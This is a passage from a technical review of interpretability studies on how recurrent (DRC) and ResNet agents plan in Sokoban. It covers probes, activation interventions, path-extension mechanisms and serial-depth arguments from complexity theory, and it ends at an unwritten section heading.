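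An average of about half is still a strong effect, given that the researchers changed the activations only at the box's current square and the other squares still contained the old plan. When they stopped intervening, the DRC usually went back to a better plan. In one small level with two equally good routes, the agent normally walked three steps to the right, then turned round and went left. Intervening on the first step was enough to make it commit to one route.

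Bush and colleagues tested whole routes instead of single pushes. They designed levels where either the agent or a box could take a short route or a long one, and the agent chose the short route if left alone. They made 25 levels of each type and produced 200 by rotating and reflecting them. In each level, they added the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a comparison, they also used random vectors of similar size:

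| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked much better than random ones at every layer. Results for the random vectors varied a lot, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some of them evidently diverted the agent quite often. This makes the result for box routes at layer 1 the least convincing of the six.

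Interventions on the agent's own steps worked over 90% of the time in the Cambridge levels but only 7.1% of the time in FAR.AI's test. Differences between the levels probably explain much of this gap. In the Cambridge levels, the agent was choosing how to walk to a separate area that held all the boxes. FAR.AI's test used ordinary play on difficult levels, where the agent is often pushing a box or getting into position to push one. The network seems to plan the pushes first and fit the agent's steps around them, so changing the steps alone has little effect unless the agent is just walking.

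Plans also become more accurate when the DRC has more time. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps in 1,000 levels and applied their probes after each of the 15 ticks. The F1 scores for box pushes and agent steps both rose over those ticks. FAR.AI found the same with its own DRC, whose plans also became longer. These results fit the higher success rates after thinking steps, although a rising F1 score only shows that the plan is getting closer to what the agent will do.

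### Plans in the ResNets

A ResNet can't improve a plan from one move to the next, but it could build one from scratch each time it sees the board. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on FAR.AI's ResNet with a probe that reads the activations of all its residual blocks together. The probe has an F1 score of 84.5% for box pushes, close to the DRC's 86.4%. But the two probes had different inputs and different levels:

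| | DRC(3,3) | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | hard | medium |
| Numbers the probe reads per square | 192 | 1,024 |
| F1 score for box pushes | 86.4% | 84.5% |
| Box pushes predicted correctly 50 steps ahead | at least 90% | 80% |

The ResNet's probe used easier levels and over five times as many inputs, so the similar scores don't show that the two plans are equally good. Cambridge's scores aren't comparable with these either. Its probes read one layer at a time on unfiltered levels, and it averages the F1 score over the five answers, while FAR.AI pools all the predictions. An F1 score is also weak evidence of whether a plan works. The ResNet solved only about 60% of the levels that FAR.AI used for its probe.

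When Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on each layer of the ResNet separately, the best score was 63.9%, and accuracy improved mainly over the first four layers. They suggest that different layers compute different parts of the plan, which would explain why the combined probe does so much better. The plan did not become more accurate from one environment step to the next, as expected for a network without memory.

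The introduction to FAR.AI's paper describes the ResNet's plan as causal, but the paper's ResNet experiments show only that the network's future pushes can be predicted from its activations. They don't test whether the network uses this information to choose its moves.

Bush and colleagues intervened on their own 24-block ResNet. Their probes for box pushes become more accurate until about layer 10 and then get worse, while their probes for the agent's steps improve until about layer 16. They suggest that the network first plans how to move the boxes and then how the agent must walk to do it. They found a similar order in a DRC(9,1), where the box plan is clearest in layers 6 to 8 and the agent's route in layers 8 and 9.

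When the researchers made the probe vectors four times as large, interventions at this ResNet's first layer worked very well for both agent and box routes. At later layers, the researchers could change the agent's route more easily than a box's, which fits the idea that the network settles the box plan first.

Interventions worked surprisingly well at the first layer, where the probes were less accurate than at later layers. Bush and colleagues think the network may form a rough plan there and refine it in later layers, which would make changing the rough plan especially effective. But the result doesn't prove that the first layer already contains a plan, because a large change there can affect everything the later layers compute. For example, adding the vector for "never" to a square might simply make it look blocked. The network would then plan around it, and the agent would take the long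 route even if the first layer contained no plan.

The researchers also show the box plan developing over the first ten layers in four levels. It becomes a complete solution in only two of them. They call all of this evidence preliminary, which seems right. The ResNet probably forms plans, but the evidence that these plans control its moves is much weaker than for the DRC.

### How the DRC builds its plan

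Probes can find a plan without showing how the network made it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues examine the channels and weights of FAR.AI's DRC(3,3) to work out much of how it makes plans.

The three ConvLSTM layers have 96 output channels in total. The researchers inspected all of them and found 20 that store box pushes, with separate channels for each direction. A high value at a square in a "push right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it to the right. Another 10 channels store the agent's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Most of the other 37 mark targets, pick out the next move or have no clear meaning.

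To test these labels, they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from the board. The success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The network had never trained without its stored plan, so the drop is partly due to its poor handling of the disruption.

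Changing the box and agent channels directly made the agent take a different action in 88.1% of cases, compared with a best-case figure of 82.5% for the earlier box probe. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The plan starts around the boxes, the agent and the targets, where the encoder's weights put positive values into the path channels on a few squares. The ConvLSTM's convolutions then extend these short path segments. In a "push right" channel, one set of weights copies a high value to the next square on the right, which extends a path forward from a box. Another set copies it to the next square on the left, which extends a path backward from a target.

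Here is a simplified example, with a box (`$`) that has to go eight squares to the right to reach a target (`.`). Each `>` marks a square where the "push right" channel is active:

```
board           $ - - - - - - - .
encoder         > - - - - - - > -
after 1 layer   > > - - - - > > -
after 2 layers  > > > - - > > > -
after 3 layers  > > > > > > > > -
```

The two ends of the path meet after three layers, which is one tick. If the path grew only from the box, it would need seven layers. The same weights apply to every square, so the network can also extend paths for all four boxes at once.

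With 3 by 3 convolutions, a path can grow by at most one square per layer at each end. For DRC(3,3), the limit is therefore three squares per tick and nine per environment step. Actual growth seems to be slower. On a 20 by 20 level, the researchers report paths reaching 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target "within the first four steps". The caption of the picture they cite gives the time as the first tick of the second step, which is the fourth tick overall. If by "steps" they meant ticks, the paths grew by about two squares per tick.

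The network turns a path using weights that pass a value from one direction's channel to another's. These are weaker than the weights for going straight, so a path normally turns only when it can't continue straight. Walls and other obstacles add negative values to the path channels, which keeps paths from running through the obstacles. Targets and boxes also add negative values at the ends of a path so that it doesn't overshoot.

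Two routes for one box can be active at the same time. In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes appeared during the first step. The "push down" and "push right" channels suppress each other wherever they overlap, so a small difference in strength grew until only one route remained. When the researchers removed the connections between these channels, both routes stayed active.

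This suppression would cause trouble if two boxes had to pass through the same square in different directions. The network therefore has separate channels for pushes within about 10 steps and for pushes 10 to 50 steps ahead. The later push stays in a long-term channel, where the earlier one can't suppress it, and moves to a short-term channel after the first box has passed.

Negative values can also remove part of a path that has already formed. The researchers show this on a level where a path growing back from the target reaches a junction. The path continues straight up because the weights for going straight are stronger, turns at a wall and then runs into another wall. The second wall produces a negative value, which the extension weights carry back along the path just as they carried positive values forward. The path weakens as far back as the junction, and the other branch becomes active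 and connects with the path from the box.

When Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at that last wall positive, the network kept the bad branch and planned a route through the wall. They repeated the test on 512 levels, using cases where part of a path had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. Making the value positive stopped the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They expect the lower figure for short-term channels because negative values there also have other causes, such as competition between directions.

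The network then turns the finished box plan into a move. The channels for the agent's steps copy the pushes, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box, and add a route to the box. Four more channels pick out the step at the agent's current position, and another four spread that choice over the whole board, where the dense layer can read it. After the move, the new image cancels the part of the plan that the agent has just carried out.

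The analysis also helps explain why the DRC fails on large zigzag levels, even with more thinking steps. On a 40 by 40 level, the values along a path fade as the path grows, and the network can't extend it beyond about 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 by 25, compared with 15 by 15 before the change. The researchers used the same kind of replacement output stage as before, so that stage can't have been the main cause of the failures. With much larger weights, the network can get stuck on a bad route and its other activations become chaotic.

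Four other DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random starts, have similar channels and extension weights. In the main network, the competition between directions appears within the first 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan the network chooses.

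### Is this search?

A network can have a plan without having searched for it, for example if it has learned rules that produce a good route directly. In FAR.AI's first paper, Taufeeque and colleagues define search as producing several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. Bush and colleagues also say that an agent must evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences, but they do not require an explicit model of the game.

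The researchers think the DRC does this, and describe its method as resembling a parallel search from both ends. Their main evidence is a set of levels in which the plan changes before the agent acts on it. In one, for the first three ticks, the network plans to push two boxes to the same target, which is the only one that one of the boxes can reach. Over the next two ticks, it changes the plan to send the other box elsewhere. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a level, the network found another route. It also connected boxes to targets on boards with no agent, although it sometimes lost the plan again after many steps.

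These examples come from levels that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see, and don't show how often such revisions happen in ordinary play. A plan can also improve without any comparison of outcomes. For instance, a strong connection between one box and a target could suppress a weaker path from another box.

In FAR.AI's first paper, the researchers concluded with low confidence that the DRC doesn't search. They based this partly on the comparison with A\* and partly on the fact that they had seen plans change but had not found several plans present at once, or any comparison of their values. They trained probes to predict the critic's estimate of the points still to come. Probes that read the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in this estimate, probably by counting the squares the agent was going to step on, since that number almost determines the score.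 Probes that read single squares explained 41% to 79%, and the researchers saw no sign that these probes were reading the values of rival plans.

The path-channels work changes part of this account. It shows that the network can represent two routes at once, has a mechanism for choosing between them, and can abandon a failed branch to try another. Taufeeque and colleagues now compare the path channels to a value function, because positive values spread from targets, negative values spread from obstacles, and the network selects the stronger path.

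The strength of a path is not an estimate of how many points it will earn. In one experiment, the network was started with two routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because that route reached the target with a higher activation. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter one. In normal play, shorter routes tend to win because they reach the target sooner.

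The DRC produces partial plans and chooses between them, but its evaluation seems fairly crude. Wall values can show that a route is impossible, and the competition then favours the strongest remaining route. This is a search for box routes in a loose sense, but it doesn't meet FAR.AI's stricter definition because the network has not been shown to predict each plan's outcome and choose the best plan.

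The hardest cases for this account are levels where no walls block a route but the agent can't get behind the box to push it, or where using the route would cut off another box. Bush and colleagues show the DRC dropping such routes, but the backtracking test with walls doesn't explain how it detects the problem. Tracing the activations on these levels would show whether the network computes the consequences of a push or relies on learned patterns that indicate a bad route.

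It is also unclear whether a ResNet builds plans in the same way as the DRC. Bush and colleagues see paths growing from both boxes and targets in their ResNet, and in one level it changes its plan after assigning two boxes to the same target. But the path-channels paper analyzes only the DRC and cautions that other networks may learn a different method. A ResNet's layers don't share weights, so researchers could check for the DRC's method by looking for similar extension weights in successive layers of FAR.AI's released ResNet.

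## Serial depth in each network

The DRC extends a path by at most one square per layer at each end, so the length of the routes it can work out depends on how many layers run in sequence. A network's serial depth is the number of computations that must happen one after another, each using the result of the last. Complexity theorists use the same measure for circuits of logic gates. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) defines a circuit's depth as the length of the longest path from an input to an output, and its size as the total number of gates.

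### Depth, size and reach

A network can gain weights and computation without becoming any deeper. For example, doubling a convolution's output channels adds multiplications that can all run at the same time as the existing ones. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones, because each blank in the hard puzzle depends on the others.

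Networks can also have the same depth but different numbers of weights. For example, DRC(1,9), DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1) all perform nine ConvLSTM updates per move. Guez and colleagues found that DRC(1,9) played worse than the other two despite the equal depth.

The receptive field is the part of the board that can influence a given number in the network. It grows with depth, but larger windows also widen it, and the DRC's pool-and-inject extends it to the whole board in a single tick. Having information about a route is different from having followed it. In this corridor, A and B are two squares apart, but the walk between them takes ten steps:

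```
#####
#   #
# # #
# # #
# # #
#A#B#
#####
```

After four 3 by 3 convolutions, the features at A can depend on every square of the corridor, which is all the information needed to tell whether the way to B is open. But four layers may be too few to compute the answer. If each layer marks the squares next to those already marked as reachable, the marks take ten layers to get from A to B, or five if they spread from both ends. Sokoban constantly requires this kind of check, because the agent can push a box only if it can get to the square behind it.

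Instead of going one square at a time, a network could find all pairs of squares within two steps of each other, then combine those to find pairs within four steps, then eight, then sixteen. This would connect A and B in four rounds, but the network would have to track pairs of squares, and an 8 by 8 area has 2,016 pairs. Convolutions, which apply one rule to small windows, are poorly suited to this. The depth a problem needs therefore depends partly on the method and on how much the network can compute in parallel.

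### Layers within one move

Within one move, the ResNet is deeper than DRC(3,3). The ResNet applies 27 convolutions, in nine sections of three. DRC(3,3) applies two encoder convolutions and nine ConvLSTM updates, for a total of 11. The dense layer and outputs at the end add the same depth to both networks.

The ResNet's lead in depth depends on what counts as one computation. In the FAR.AI networks, as Taufeeque and colleagues describe them, the encoder has no non-linear function between its two convolutions, so a single larger convolution could replace them. The first convolution in each section of the ResNet also has no ReLU before it, which leaves 18 ReLUs on the longest path through the nine sections. Each ConvLSTM update applies one non-linear step to compute the gates and new content, then another to the updated memory, so nine updates also apply 18 in sequence. If only successive non-linear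 steps are counted, the two networks are equally deep within a move.

The ResNet has enough depth to follow quite long routes. A corridor that winds up and down the 8 by 8 playable area can be 35 squares long. Marks that spread from both ends at one square per layer would meet after 17 layers, which is within either count.

Solving a level usually requires several routes, some of which depend on others. Each push changes which squares the agent can reach, so the best route for the second box may depend on where the first one ends up. The network can plan routes in parallel if the boxes don't interfere with each other, but otherwise the depth needed for one route may add to the depth needed for the next.

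### The chain across moves

The ResNet's activations never have more than 27 convolutions behind them, but the DRC's chain continues from move to move. For DRC($D$,$N$), the longest chain of ConvLSTM updates behind the move at step $t$ has length

$$D \times N \times t,$$

which is $9t$ for DRC(3,3). The table compares this with the ResNet's 27 convolutions and leaves out the DRC's encoder:

| Environment step | ResNet | DRC(3,3) | DRC(1,1) | DRC(3,3) without the top-down connection |
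|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 3 | 11 |
| 4 | 27 | 36 | 4 | 14 |
| 30 | 27 | 270 | 30 | 92 |
| 1, after five thinking steps | 27 | 54 | 6 | 20 |

DRC(3,3) matches the ResNet's serial depth on the third step and exceeds it on the fourth. Over a 30-step solution, its chain of serial updates is ten times as long as the ResNet's. Five thinking steps add 45 updates before the first move, which increases the depth available for that move from a third of the ResNet's to twice the ResNet's. DRC(1,1) doesn't exceed the ResNet's depth until step 28, when it has usually already made its most important pushes.

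The last column of the table shows how much the total depends on the top-down connection from the top layer to the bottom one. Without it, a chain can only continue to the next tick or climb to the next layer, so its length is $3t + 2$ instead of $9t$. When Guez and colleagues removed the connection, the network's serial depth over a level fell by about two thirds, but its performance fell very little. This suggests that solving most unfiltered levels takes far fewer than 270 sequential updates, although the network may have learned a different method that suited the shorter chain.

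The counts in the table are also upper limits because the longest chain begins with the first image. When the agent pushes a box, the box's new position enters the network with the next image and passes through only two encoder convolutions and nine updates before the next move. The long chain is therefore most useful for conclusions that remain true from move to move, such as which target a box should go to.

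A network can also run many steps in sequence while doing little serial computation. Liu and colleagues prove this for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise over many steps. If the network that removes the noise has fixed depth, then under certain conditions even infinitely many steps add only a constant amount of serial computation. The proof doesn't cover the DRC, but extra ticks often add little there too. On medium levels, its success rate stops improving after about six thinking steps, or 54 extra updates.

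### How far back training reaches

Training passes gradients back through 20 environment steps, so it can directly shape chains of up to 20 × 9 = 180 updates. The chain length grows from 9 updates for the first move in each 20-step stretch to 180 for the last, and averages about 95.

The forget gate can shorten the useful part of the serial chain by erasing earlier memory content. Each layer updates its memory 60 times in 20 steps. If the gate stayed at 0.9, about 0.2% of the original content would remain after 60 updates ($0.9^{60} \approx 0.002$). At 0.99, about 55% would remain. Greater depth also makes training harder, because recurrence and extra layers often make gradients more variable, as Liu and colleagues point out.

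The network can still use chains longer than 180 updates because it applies the same weights on every tick. If it learns during training to extend a path by one square, it can keep doing so after the twentieth step.

### Re-planning from each board

The ResNet's moves are still linked through the game, because each pass through the network starts from the board left by the previous move. After a good push, a box is closer to its target and the remaining problem is usually shorter. A network that can't work out a whole level in 27 convolutions might therefore still solve it if it finds a good move on each pass. Over 30 moves, it applies 810 convolutions.

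Very little of the computation gets through this connection, because a choice between four moves carries at most two bits. FAR.AI's DRC(3,3), by comparison, carries 3 × 64 × 100 = 19,200 numbers from one move to the next. Guez and colleagues describe deep ResNets as "incapable of caching implicit iterative planning steps over time steps". For example, if the ResNet computes that a box has to take a longer route, it has to compute this again on the next pass, because the next board shows where the box is but not which route it has to take.

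A single pass per move is often enough for the ResNet. If the agent takes a wrong step without pushing a box, it can walk back, and it can undo some pushes from the other side of the box. Early pushes that it can't undo are more dangerous, because the ResNet must choose each one in a single pass with most of the level still ahead. If such a push blocks a route that the agent needs 20 moves later, the network may detect the problem in a later pass but can't repair it.

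The DRC faces the same danger on its first two moves, which it chooses with less serial depth than the ResNet has. It usually has more time to compute before it places a box on a target. Taufeeque and colleagues report that this takes more than six steps on average for the first box, even without thinking steps, and by then the DRC's chain is more than 54 updates long. However, it may first push a box well before that.

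### What fixed depth rules out

Complexity theory makes precise the claim that depth limits what a network can compute. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth whose size grows only polynomially with the length of the input. These circuits use threshold gates, which count the 1s in their input and compare the total with a fixed number. For example, a gate that tests for at most three 1s outputs 0 for the input 110011, which has four. In the uniform version of the class, a single program that uses very little memory must be able to construct the circuits for all input sizes.

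Merrill and Sabharwal prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can solve only problems in uniform $\mathsf{TC}^0$ when their numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends this limit to precisions far higher than those used in practice. Liu and colleagues report that the same limit holds for ordinary multilayer networks with fixed depth and precision. A convolutional network is a special case of these, with most weights set to zero and the rest shared between squares, so the limit also applies to the ResNet.

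Merrill and Sabharwal list AI planning among the problems that their transformers can't solve exactly. For some others on the list, such as systems of linear equations, the result depends on an unproven assumption. The result for planning doesn't, because computers with logarithmic memory provably solve fewer problems than those with polynomial memory. Sokoban in general is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with polynomial memory. A ResNet design with fixed depth and polynomial size therefore can't solve every Sokoban level on boards of every size.

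This is very little reason to favour the DRC, however. If the number of ticks grows only polynomially with the size of the board, the DRC also does only polynomial computation, which most complexity theorists believe is too little for a PSPACE-complete problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that for problems harder than those in P, the class solvable in polynomial time, the main obstacle is the need for exponential computation rather than serial computation. Sokoban's PSPACE-completeness is a reason to expect both networks to fail on large enough levels.

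The theoretical case for recurrence concerns problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if no network of polynomial width can solve it with a depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size. Their standard example is computing the output of a given logic circuit, where each gate needs the results of earlier gates. Most researchers believe such problems exist, but nobody has proved it. Assuming they do, Liu and colleagues show that some sequential decision problems have no good policy that a shallow network can carry out. They constructed those problems for the proof, so the result doesn't apply directly to Sokoban.

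It is hard to tell whether a task needs depth just by looking at it. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) studies how to propagate information through deep trees of prerequisite concepts. The paper leaves open what general $\mathsf{TC}^0$ circuits can do on this task, even though it seems to call for a long chain of steps.

### Ten by ten boards with four boxes

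All of these results concern inputs that grow without limit, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that the same problems may be easy when the input is small. Boxoban levels have a fixed size and a fixed number of boxes. Four boxes and an agent on 64 playable squares have at most

$$\binom{64}{4} \times 60 = 38{,}122{,}560$$

possible positions, and walls reduce this number further. To solve a level is to find a path from the starting position to one where every box is on a target.

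The doubling method from the corridor also works here, with whole positions in place of squares. The first round finds all pairs of positions within two moves of each other, the second finds those within four, and seven rounds cover every solution within the 120-step limit, since $2^7 = 128$. As the board grows, the number of positions for four boxes grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of squares, which is polynomial. Four-box Sokoban is therefore a parallel problem by Liu and colleagues' definition, not an inherently serial one. The PSPACE result applies only if the number of boxes grows too.

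No real network could use this shortcut. A table of all pairs of 38 million positions would have about 1.5 quadrillion entries, while FAR.AI's ResNet has 3 million parameters. The shortcut is an extreme case of a trade-off that Liu and colleagues emphasize, in which a network can often be shallower if it is much wider. Serial depth may matter a great deal for networks of realistic size, but we can't use complexity theory to determine how much these levels need.

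Liu and colleagues also note that a parallel method may solve most cases that occur in practice, even when the general problem is serial. This seems true of the unfiltered levels, since FAR.AI's ResNet solves nearly all of them. The network fails most of the hard levels, and insufficient depth is one possible reason.

Some experimental evidence suggests that depth helps more than width in reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues plot results from another group in which a network with 8 layers of 256 units controlled a simulated humanoid better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units. Both networks have a fixed depth, so they belong to the same complexity class, and complexity theory can't explain why the deeper one did better. The deeper network had no memory, so its advantage came from extra layers within a single pass, which a ResNet can also have.

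## Whether serial depth explains the recurrent network's lead

The DRC solves more levels than the ResNet, and from its fourth move on it also has a longer chain of computation behind each move. It is tempting to conclude that the longer chain is the reason it plays better. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Choosing early pushes well takes a long chain of computations, each using the result of the last.
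2. The ResNet's chain ends with each move.
3. The DRC continues its chain from move to move through its state.
4. The DRC plays better because its chain is longer.

The ResNet's design guarantees that its chain of serial computation ends with each move, apart from the little information that the board carries over to the next. The other steps in the argument depend on what trained networks do, and the last step has the weakest support.

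### How much depth good pushes need

Most unfiltered levels can be solved with very little serial depth. Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) with its state reset at every step, and it solved about 95% of unfiltered levels with two encoder convolutions, one ConvLSTM update and a dense layer. With DeepMind's window sizes, each position in that ConvLSTM layer depends on a patch of the board less than five squares wide, so only the dense layer could combine information from the whole board. The ResNet has 27 convolutions and solved 96% after a billion steps of training.

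Lack of depth is a poor explanation for the ResNet's slow start. After 20 million steps, the ResNet solved only 14% of unfiltered levels, although a much shallower network without memory can learn to solve nearly all of them.

The medium levels are different because this shallow network failed each of them ten times in a row. FAR.AI's ResNet, which also has no memory, solves 59.4% of them, so extra layers within a move seem to help there. But the ResNet's main body also has about ten times as many weights as a single ConvLSTM layer, and any new network would probably solve some levels that the old one kept failing.

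FAR.AI's DRC(1,1), which does keep its state, also gives some support to the idea that long plans need depth. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to read its box plan on medium levels and got an F1 score of 72.3%. The probe predicted near-future pushes well but did worse on distant ones than the same kind of probe did on DRC(3,3). We would expect this if a long plan takes many updates, since DRC(1,1) makes only one per move. But DRC(1,1) also does about an eighth as much computation as DRC(3,3), so depth may not be the reason.

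Thinking steps help separate the effect of serial depth from that of the networks' other differences. Eight thinking steps would give DRC(1,1) nine updates before its first move, as many as DRC(3,3) makes without any. With the best number of thinking steps FAR.AI tried, DRC(1,1) improved by roughly 5 percentage points, about as much as DRC(3,3). Yet DRC(1,1) was more than 17 points behind on medium levels. Extra depth before the first move doesn't make up for whatever else DRC(1,1) lacks, although the network still makes only one update for each later move.

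Long chains of serial computation probably matter on a minority of difficult levels. On about 7% of medium levels, DRC(3,3) failed without extra thinking steps but succeeded with six, and further steps brought no improvement on average.

### Whether the DRC uses its long chain

Erasing what the trained DRC's path channels had stored reduced its success rate by more than half, so the network depends on its state. But this doesn't show that it needs a long chain of serial steps. Suppose it has computed that box A must go to the left-hand target. If it stores this result, it can use the next move to work on an unrelated problem, such as a route for box B on the other side of the board. This gives it more total computation, but neither problem needs a longer chain. The chain matters only if the second problem depends on the answer to the first, for example because box A will block box B's route.

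The DRC's plans keep improving while the board stays the same, which is the best evidence that it extends its chain. Bush and colleagues also compared three DRCs that each make nine updates per move. DRC(9,1) took more environment steps to form its plans than DRC(3,3) or DRC(1,9), so it evidently carries unfinished plans from one move to the next and keeps developing them.

That comparison also shows that nine updates in one network aren't equivalent to nine in another. In DRC(9,1), the box plan is clearly readable only in layers 6 to 8, each of which updates its memory once per move. In DRC(3,3), all three layers hold the plan, and each updates three times per move. If only layers that store a path can extend it, DRC(9,1) can extend a path three times per move and DRC(3,3) can do so nine times. This is a guess, because nobody has traced the weights of DRC(9,1) as FAR.AI did for DRC(3,3).

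DRC(9,1) also seems to use different layers for different stages of planning. Interventions on its box plan were much more successful at layer 6 than at layer 8, even though the probe was slightly more accurate at layer 8. Interventions on the agent's route worked better in later layers. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network finalizes the box plan around layer 6 and then computes the agent's route. Some of its depth is therefore used for a fixed sequence of stages rather than for longer plans.

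### Equal depth, unequal results

If serial depth decided how well a network plays, networks with chains of the same length should do about equally well. They often don't:

| Networks compared | Expected if depth were decisive | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) and ResNet | DRC better | DRC better |
| DRC(1,1) and ResNet (FAR.AI) | ResNet better, since its chain is longer for the first 26 moves | ResNet better |
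| DRC(3,3), DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) | about equal | DRC(1,9) clearly worse |
| DRC(3,3) and flat LSTM(3,3) | about equal | 99% and 74% of unfiltered levels |
| DRC(3,3) with and without its top-down connection | much worse without | slightly worse without |

Both comparisons with the ResNet gave the expected results, although FAR.AI's doubtful result for DRC(1,1) could also be due to that network's small amount of computation per move.

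The Cambridge results for DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) are harder to reconcile with the argument. Both agents trained for 100 million steps with the same recipe:

| | DRC(9,1) | DRC(1,9) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvLSTM updates per move | 9 | 9 |
| Layers with their own weights | 9 | 1 |
| Unseen levels solved | 94.2% | 84.9% |
| Extra medium levels solved with five thinking steps | 5.3% | 0.8% |

DRC(1,9) failed 2.6 times as many levels as DRC(9,1). At the same point in training, FAR.AI's ResNet failed 2.7 times as many as its DRC(3,3). So two recurrent networks with the same serial depth can differ nearly as much as the ResNet and DRC(3,3) do. Each comparison uses only one agent of each kind, but DeepMind also found DRC(1,9) less effective in longer training.

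DRC(1,9) isn't obviously better than a ResNet. FAR.AI's ResNet solved 87.8% of unfiltered levels after 100 million steps, slightly more than DRC(1,9), even though the Cambridge recipe used to train DRC(1,9) makes 16 times as many weight updates over the same number of steps. The recipes also differ in other ways, so DRC(1,9) could score higher than the ResNet if both were trained the same way.

The five thinking steps added 45 updates to each network's chain. DRC(1,9)'s plan became more accurate during those steps, but this hardly changed how many levels it solved. It may not have enough memory to use the extra steps. Its single layer has 32 output channels, while FAR.AI's DRC(3,3) uses 59 channels just for paths, with separate ones for different directions and for near and distant pushes. DRC(1,9) would have to fit all of that, and everything else it computes, into about half as many channels.

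The flat LSTM(3,3) shows that a long serial computation is little use without a suitable memory layout. It has three layers and three ticks, like DRC(3,3), and about as many parameters by DeepMind's printed counts. But it compresses the encoded board from 3,200 numbers to 200 before its recurrent layers receive it, and it carries 1,200 numbers between moves, while DRC(3,3) carries 19,200. Its memory also isn't laid out like the board, so it can't apply the same pushing rule to every square at once.

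These comparisons rule out the claim that serial depth alone determines performance. Greater serial depth could still explain the DRC's lead, provided the network also has a memory laid out like the board and enough channels. Testing that requires removing the carried state and changing nothing else.

### Removing the carried state

Anokhin and colleagues come closest to this by training networks with and without a carried state. Both versions have gates and a grid of activations and were trained the same way, so those shared features can't explain why the one without a carried state failed several times as many levels.

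The total amount of computation doesn't seem to explain the lead either. The recurrent network on the small budget matched a memoryless one with 52 times as many blocks. The recurrent network would need 52 moves to do as much computation as the memoryless one does in a single move, and the median solution for the unfiltered training levels takes only 30. It must gain something from doing the computation in sequence, having a memory at all, or being easier to train. Easier training is a real possibility, since 50 million steps may be too few for the much larger network.

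They also tried different arrangements of the recurrent network at the same budget. On the small budget, the results were:

| Layers in sequence per move | Blocks side by side in each layer | Width of each block | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 128 | 86.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 64 | 91.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 64 | 92.7% |
| 8 | 2 | 32 | 86.1% |
| 16 | 1 | 32 | 79.0% |

Arranging four blocks of width 64 as two layers or as four made no clear difference. With sixteen blocks of width 32, the network with sixteen layers did 7 points worse than the one with eight. This fits the idea that a network needs fewer layers per move if its chain of computation can grow over many moves. But deep, narrow networks may also learn more slowly, and training was short.

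Depth may not explain all of the memoryless networks' failures, because some could be endless loops on levels they could still have solved. In the test, every agent always took its most probable move, so one without memory could return to an earlier position and repeat the same moves. A recurrent agent can escape because its state is different the second time. Counting these loops, or sampling moves from the agents' probabilities, would show how much of the gap they cause.

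### Other explanations for the lead

Reusing weights probably accounts for some of the DRC's fast start. DRC(9,1), which doesn't reuse weights within a move, learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but ended up performing about as well on unfiltered levels. Reuse within a move therefore seems to affect how fast a DRC learns more than how well it finally plays. Such reuse isn't necessary for a lead over memoryless networks, since the networks of Anokhin and colleagues don't have it either. Any recurrent network also reuses its weights from one move to the next, and the effect of this is hard to separate from the effect of having a memory.

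The ResNet may also just be harder to train, since it started learning more slowly than the plain convolutional network. Researchers could check this with fairly little compute by tuning the learning rate for the ResNet alone.

Gates matter for training a recurrent network, since the version without them was unstable. But gates alone can't produce the lead, because the memoryless networks of Anokhin and colleagues have them too. Their forget gate has no effect, since it multiplies a cell state of zero, but their input and output gates still work. A ResNet with gates might still play better than one without.

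It is less clear how much the DRC gains from receiving the encoded board at every layer on every tick. Guez and colleagues didn't report a test without this repeated input. They did remove a related connection, the vision shortcut, which carries the encoded board past the recurrent layers to the output stage. Removing it made little difference, which they say is probably because every layer already receives the board.

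The DRC's grid-shaped memory explains why it beats the flat LSTM on Sokoban. The ResNet's activations also form a grid, so the layout can help explain the DRC's lead over the ResNet only in combination with the state that carries over.

Guez and colleagues concluded that both a network's capacity and its iterative computation drive performance, and that spatial recurrent states contribute significantly. This claim is more modest than the serial-depth argument and fits the results better. Capacity can't explain why the DRC beats the ResNet, which has more weights, but it helps explain the differences among DRCs.

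### Experiments that could settle it

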